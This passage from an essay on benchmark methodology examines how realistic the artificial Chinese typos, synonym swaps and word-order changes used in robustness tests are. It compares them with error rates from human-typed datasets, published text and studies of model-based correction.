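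The number of checked questions also matters. If a reviewer finds no flawed questions in a random sample of 30, the true rate of flawed questions could still be almost 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Finding five in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 11 percent. Checking a few hundred questions would be little work compared with running CLEVA's 9 million queries.

The best check is to have people answer the altered questions. This tests both premises at once, because people will lose accuracy if the answer has changed or if they can no longer find it. Each person should see only one version of a question, since someone who has read the original already knows what the typo stands for. Suppose people's accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent and a model's falls from 90 to 80. The people's five-point loss suggests that up to half of the model's loss may come from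 the questions. This is only a rough correction, because people and models may fail on different questions. Li and colleagues do not mention such a human baseline when they describe their recipe.

### The case for unnatural text

One could object that these requirements are too strict. Engineers test a bridge with more weight than it will normally carry, and an evaluator might likewise use worse text than most users would write. Unnatural text can reveal what a model relies on. BERT's reaction to 部好 shows that it depended heavily on the character 不 and ignored the other complaints, which a well-written review would not have exposed. The documentation for HELM's English synonym perturbation warns that it might produce ungrammatical text.

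The objection is right about naturalness, but the test still needs a correct reference answer. A stress test is informative only if people agree on what counts as failure. If a substitution turns "I want to buy milk" into "I want to buy a dairy cow", a model that answers "a dairy cow" hasn't made a mistake. An evaluator who uses unnatural text should also present the score as a measure of how well a model copes with damaged text, not as an estimate of its everyday accuracy.

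Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, give an example of each kind of failure. They asked Qwen 2.5-72B to grade pupils' short English answers to science questions, then altered the answers. Synonym substitution harmed grading the most. Typos, scanning errors and extra words did less harm, while paraphrasing and added hyphens had almost no effect or helped slightly.

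One question was what happens when someone closes a switch in a circuit. A pupil answered "The motor will go on", which the model accepted. The program changed this to "The alarm will go off", and the model rejected it because the circuit had no alarm. Deng and colleagues agree that the rejection was correct. The reference grade was wrong for the new answer, so it would be a mistake to count the rejection as a lack of robustness.

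In the other case, a pupil had explained that topaz was the hardest of several minerals because none of the tools could scratch it. The altered answer contained phrases such as "none others them same materials", and a human grader might well have rejected it too. But the model's stated reason was that the pupil had named quartz instead of topaz, and the altered answer doesn't mention quartz. Inventing content is a fault even when the rejection is defensible, though in this case it took a very unnatural sentence to expose it.

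Deng and colleagues describe only these two cases, so they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from bad substitutions. Paraphrasing didn't lower the model's accuracy, which suggests the share was large. If the model were sensitive to any change of wording, it should have done worse on paraphrases too.

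## Whether the artificial errors resemble the ones people make

A perturbed question can keep its answer and still contain an error that nobody would make. Artificial errors are realistic if they match the kinds and frequencies of errors in real input. Realistic text can sound unnatural. For example, 我想买一部新收集 ("I want to buy a new 'collect'") is not normal Chinese, but a typist could easily pick 收集 instead of 手机 ("phone"). Replacing 手机 with 首级 ("severed head") is both unnatural and unrealistic, because an input method would rarely offer that word after "buy a new".

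How often the artificial errors occur matters as much as what kind they are. A test that uses realistic errors, but ten times as many as people make, can show which ones cause a model to make mistakes, but it will overstate how much accuracy drops for users.

### Where typing errors come from

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who also developed the pinyin-based tokens, collected most of the examples below for *READIN*, a set of test questions that people retyped or read aloud. The accent example comes from logs of a commercial question-answering service studied in *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

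| Source of error | Example | Can same-pinyin substitution produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidate | 里程 (lǐchéng, "mileage") → 历程 (lìchéng, "course") | Yes |
| Wrong candidate after typing only initials (yjl) | 要尽力 (yào jìnlì, "must try hard") → 药剂量 (yào jìliàng, "drug dosage") | No |
| Two syllables read as one (tie) | 提额 (tí é, "raise the limit") → 贴 (tiē, "stick") | No |
| Letters in the wrong order | 二 (èr, "two") → 热 (rè, "hot") | No |
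| Regional accent | 高适 (Gāo Shì, a poet) → 高四 (gāo sì, "fourth year of high school") | No |
| Speech recognition | 花 (huā, "flower") → 画 (huà, "paint"); 浸信 (jìnxìn, "Baptist") → 情形 (qíngxíng, "situation") | Only the first |

Si and colleagues checked recordings of 240 typed sentences to see how the errors arose. In 39 percent of cases, the typist entered the full pinyin correctly and then picked the wrong candidate, which is the only kind of error that same-pinyin substitution imitates. In another 17 percent, the typist entered initials and then picked the wrong candidate. The remaining 44 percent began with wrong letters.

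Accent errors arise because many speakers don't distinguish certain sounds and type what they say. *GUIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the pairs z/zh, c/ch, s/sh, n/l and h/f, and the endings an/ang, en/eng and in/ing. Its program corrects search queries on the video platform Kuaishou by treating characters with similar pinyin as possible confusions. The program worked best overall when it ignored tone but kept these pairs separate. That supports CLEVA's choice to ignore tone, but it doesn't prove that accent errors are rare, because merging the pairs also gives the program more chances to change correct text.

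Some errors happen when people edit what they have typed. *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone fixes the last character of 羽毛球 ("badminton") and accidentally deletes the middle one. Same-pinyin substitution can't produce this kind of error because it never removes or adds a character.

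### Questions that people typed again

READIN covers four tasks: deciding whether two customer questions mean the same thing, answering questions about a passage, turning questions into database queries, and translating news into English. Three people typed each item, each with a different input method. They had to type about 40 characters a minute and couldn't correct mistakes. Three others read it aloud into a phone, and commercial software transcribed the recordings. The speakers, ten in all, came from different regions and kept their accents.

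The typed versions had a character error rate of 17 to 19 percent, depending on the task, counting missing and extra characters. For speech, the rate was 13 to 31 percent. The table shows how models of the time performed. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which uses BLEU.

| Task | Clean | Typed, average | Typed, worst of three | Spoken, average | Spoken, worst of three |
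|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs that match | 78.9 | 42.8 | 15.2 | 27.8 | 5.7 |
| Question pairs that don't match | 65.8 | 81.9 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 73.8 |
| Reading | 69.8 | 60.8 | 46.7 | 56.0 | 40.7 |
| Database queries | 44.9 | 28.9 | 12.0 | 33.4 | 24.2 |
| Translation | 23.2 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 16.7 | 10.8 |

The gain on pairs that don't match is misleading. The model had learned to treat shared words as a sign that two questions match. Typos leave fewer shared words, so it answered "no" more often. The worst-of-three score for these pairs can exceed the clean score because, unlike HELM's worst-case accuracy, it leaves out the clean text.

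Training on artificial errors gave mixed results. Si and colleagues doubled the training data with copies containing random homophones. This raised accuracy on typed matching pairs from 42.8 to 48.3 percent but lowered the reading score from 60.8 to 53.0 on typed questions and from 69.8 to 59.3 on clean ones. A commercial typo corrector helped slightly with database queries and translation, had no effect on reading and lowered accuracy on the matching pairs. With the same extra training, a model that used pinyin-based tokens scored 54.2 percent on typed matching pairs, against 49.4 for a comparable model with ordinary tokens.

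Si and colleagues also asked two people which of two altered sentences was more likely to occur in real input. Across 160 pairs, these judges chose the sentence with typists' errors over the one with random homophones 87.5 percent of the time. Random replacement might change 病毒 ("virus") to 病独, a non-word, whereas typists tend to get the whole word wrong. This is evidence against replacing single characters, but weaker evidence against CLEVA, which replaces whole words.

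READIN has realistic kinds of errors but probably too many of them, because people usually fix the mistakes they see. The models it tests are also small ones such as RoBERTa, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Errors that reach the reader

Collections of published text contain the errors that people failed to notice. The best known collections are the three SIGHAN sets, which come from essays by learners of Chinese. Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022) argue in *CSCD-NS* that learners make different errors from native speakers. One SIGHAN essay has 错勿 for 错误 ("mistake"). The two sound the same, but a modern input method would be unlikely to suggest 错勿. Hu and colleagues therefore collected 40,000 sentences from the social network Weibo, and at least two people checked each one.

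In Hu and colleagues' sentences, 49.4 percent of the errors replaced a word of two or more characters with another real word, compared with an average of 23.3 percent in the SIGHAN sets. More than 97 percent sounded the same or nearly the same as the correct text. *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives character counts that allow a more exact comparison. The table shows the share of wrong characters that have the same toneless pinyin as the correct one.

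| Collection | Text | Same toneless pinyin |
|---|---|---|
| SIGHAN 2013 | Learners' essays | 81% |
| SIGHAN 2014 | Learners' essays | 74% |
| SIGHAN 2015 | Learners' essays | 72% |
| CSCD-NS | Weibo posts | 85% |
| MCSCSet | Medical text | 77% |
| Lemon | Seven fields, from law to novels | 61–70% |

These collections exclude most missing and extra characters. The 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues reports that such errors make up a quarter of character errors in CCTC, a set of news articles, blog posts and popular science written by native speakers. Combining the two sets of figures suggests that same-pinyin errors account for roughly 45 to 65 percent of character errors in published text.

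That is more than the 39 percent in READIN. One likely reason is that writers notice and fix nonsense such as 药剂量 ("drug dosage") at the start of a sentence about preventing a virus, but overlook a plausible word with the right sound. The percentage for chatbot questions is probably between the two, since people type them quickly but can see what they have written.

Errors that produce a normal sentence are harder to count. If someone writes 卖 ("sell") instead of 买 ("buy"), an annotator may see nothing wrong. Hu and colleagues also discarded sentences that were ambiguous or had several reasonable corrections. The real share of such errors could therefore be higher than in any of these collections.

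### How often people make them

The CCTC test set has 1,245 character errors in 13,037 sentences, or about one per 430 characters. At that rate, one 30-character question in 14 would contain an error. CLEVA's same-pinyin step alone introduces an average of up to one typo into a question of that length.

Errors are also uncommon in social media posts and search queries. Hu and colleagues used a program to set aside the 91 percent of Weibo sentences that looked correct, then found errors in 46 percent of the remaining sentences they checked. This implies that about 5 percent of all the sentences contained an error. Of the search queries that Kuaishou suggested to users, 2 percent were misspelled, even after an older corrector had checked them.

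An evaluator can still use a high typo rate to run fewer queries, provided they scale down the result afterwards. If one typo lowers a model's score by 10 percentage points and one question in fourteen has a typo, the average loss in everyday use is about 0.7 points. This calculation requires a score for questions with exactly one typo, which CLEVA's combined recipe doesn't give.

### Using an input method to create errors

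Hu and colleagues also developed a method of generating errors that imitates typing more closely than drawing them at random does. It would alter 手机 in 我想买一部新手机 as follows.

1. Give the input method the correct text before the word, 我想买一部新.
2. Enter the pinyin, shouji, sometimes with a small error.
3. Take the first suggestion if it differs from the original word. Otherwise, choose the second or third.
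4. Keep the new sentence only if a simple language model finds it sufficiently less probable than the original.

The last step keeps a new sentence only if it is less probable than the original, whereas fluency filters prefer the most ordinary sentence. This removes cases where the input method happened to produce another correct sentence, but it would also reject many silent changes such as 买 to 卖. A BERT model trained on the generated errors had a correction F1 of 40.9 without this step and 46.7 with it. When the new sentence had to be far less probable than the original, the score fell to 16.1 because the remaining errors were too obvious.

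Hu and colleagues trained BERT on errors from three sources and tested each version on real Weibo errors. The F1 score was 19.6 with random choices from lists of easily confused characters, 42.2 with speech-recognition errors and 46.7 with input-method errors. After further training on real errors, the scores rose to 64.5, 68.4 and 70.4. The input-method version had an advantage because Hu and colleagues had matched its mix of errors to the Weibo collection.

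CLEVA's program falls between the random lists and the input method in how closely its errors resemble people's. For example, the lists turned 适中 (shìzhōng, "moderate") into the non-word 誓中, while the input method gave 始终 (shǐzhōng, "always"). CLEVA could also produce 始终, but its description doesn't mention using the surrounding text or the order in which an input method lists the candidates. Even Hu and colleagues' method leaves out the errors of people who type only pinyin initials and of the many phone users who type on a nine-key pad.

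### Homophones and mistyped keys in Japanese

Japanese typists also enter sounds in Latin letters and choose from a list of candidates. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, compared five kinds of error on 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered 10 percent of the eligible words or characters in each question and left the answer options unchanged. The table gives the average accuracy of eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters.

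| Error | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.609 |
| Two keys swapped | 参加 (sanka, "participation") → 三亜k (sanak) | 0.562 |
| Wrong key | 乗せる (noseru, "place on") → の節 (nosetu) | 0.542 |
| Homophone | 参加 → 酸化 (sanka, "oxidation") | 0.605 |
| English typed in Japanese mode | minecraft → みねcらft | 0.609 |
| Wide letters | AI → ＡＩ | 0.610 |

Homophone errors lowered accuracy by 0.004, or about one and a half questions out of 384, while wrong-key errors lowered it by 0.067, or about 26 questions. In one homophone example, "As of 2024, currently" became "2024, original sin", and the model still identified the right Nintendo console.

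The homophone test was mild. The substitutes came from preset lists, so a question without any of the listed words would have stayed the same. Some pairs also have similar meanings, such as 回答 and 解答, which can both mean "answer". The keystroke test may have been too harsh, because most people would notice a stray "k" in a sentence.

The difference between homophone and wrong-letter errors probably carries over from Japanese to Chinese. A homophone leaves one wrong word that readers can sound out, while a wrong letter can change the sound and the number of characters. Chinese input methods often correct wrong letters, though, so fewer of these errors reach the reader. The size of the homophone effect is less certain to carry over, because Japanese homophones match exactly while CLEVA's typos can differ in tone, and because Chinese lacks the grammatical endings that help show a damaged word's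 role in Japanese.

Same-pinyin substitution leaves out keystroke errors, which may also be the more harmful kind in Chinese. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* simulates slips on the keyboard layouts of several languages. In its tests of 18 open models, larger models were not reliably more robust, and adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help. To simulate these slips in Chinese, a program would have to pass the mistyped letters through an input method to find out what appears on the screen.

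### Real counterparts of synonyms and swaps

Substituting good synonyms resembles the different ways people ask the same question, rather than the errors they make, so it can test whether a model answers consistently. But people who reword a question usually change its structure too, instead of replacing almost a third of its words one at a time.

Bad synonyms resemble a known kind of writing error. *CSED* (2023), a collection of Chinese semantic errors, has a category for words that don't fit their sentence, and *Linguistic Rules-Based Corpus Generation for Native Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) has one for words that don't go together. HELM's 人士 for 人 ("people") would fit either description. Such errors are much less common than typos. Errors other than wrong, missing or extra characters make up 7 to 21 percent of the total in the four collections for which the 2025 paper by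 Zhou and colleagues gives figures. A test that replaces six words in twenty using a poor synonym dictionary therefore measures how well a model handles very odd wording.

People do swap neighbouring words or characters. Qiu and colleagues' logs include 有哈弗车吗纯电版, roughly "Is there a Haval car, all-electric version?", where the normal order is 哈弗车有纯电版吗. Another query spells Murdoch as 摩克多 instead of the usual 默多克, with the first character wrong and the last two reversed.

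Word-order errors may be less common than published examples suggest, because some of those examples may be artificial. In *Overview of CTC 2021*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a contest to correct text by native speakers and list 上历史 for 历史上 ("in history") as an example of wrong order. But they created some of the contest's errors with a program that swapped neighbouring words, in both the training and test sets. *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), a survey, lists word order as one of four error types in CCTC. Word order probably makes up less than 8 percent of the errors there, since character errors make up almost 93 percent.

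None of these collections has a category for swapping two distant characters, and no common way of typing would produce such an error. A test with distant swaps can measure how much a model depends on character order, but not how often users will get wrong answers.

### Language models and real Chinese errors

Recent studies mostly test language models on correcting real errors rather than on answering questions that contain them. Qiu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B about 1,000 questions from each of three sources, and most of the questions needed correction. The table shows the share of characters that were wrong, missing or extra compared with the reference.

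| Questions | Before correction | Qwen3-8B alone | With retrieved information | With retrieval and further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering logs | 16.1% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Medical questions | 16.4% | 10.8% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Search queries | 14.8% | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.4% |

The retrieved information consisted of web page titles, similar past questions and descriptions of people, places and things. This information helped because many errors were in names. One user asked the way to 湖南市大, meaning 湖南师大 (Hunan Normal University), and the model changed this to 湖南四大 ("Hunan big four"), which doesn't exist. The model also changed correct text, replacing "remarried wife" with "ex-wife" in the query about Murdoch, and a chatbot that made the same change while answering would answer a different question.

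Larger models also had trouble with correction. In the 2025 tests by Zhou and colleagues, where half of the sentences contained errors, GPT-4o had an F1 of 45.7, DeepSeek-R1 48.9 and DeepSeek-V3 54.6. Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.0 with a method that penalised each change by how much the new character differed from the original in sound and shape. Reasoning gave R1 no advantage over V3, although it had helped greatly when a model only had to name an idiom from its homophones. Correction also requires deciding whether a sentence contains an error, and long reasoning may lead a model to "fix" correct text.

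Short queries are harder still because they give little context and may contain deliberate puns. Yang and colleagues mention 钱途 ("money prospects"), a pun on 前途 ("prospects"), which is pronounced the same way. They gave Qwen3-4B ten worked examples and asked it to correct Kuaishou queries. Only 7 percent of the queries it changed ended up correct, compared with 67 percent for their own program.

These models are either small or more than a year old, so current ones may do much better. A model that corrects errors poorly may also still answer questions well. It could understand that 湖南市大 is a university and search for it without restoring the exact name. It could also lose points for a reasonable correction that differs from the reference. READIN avoids this problem because its retyped questions come with answers. Si and colleagues have published the data, so an evaluator could give READIN's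 questions to a current model and compare the result with the model's score on CLEVA's artificial errors.
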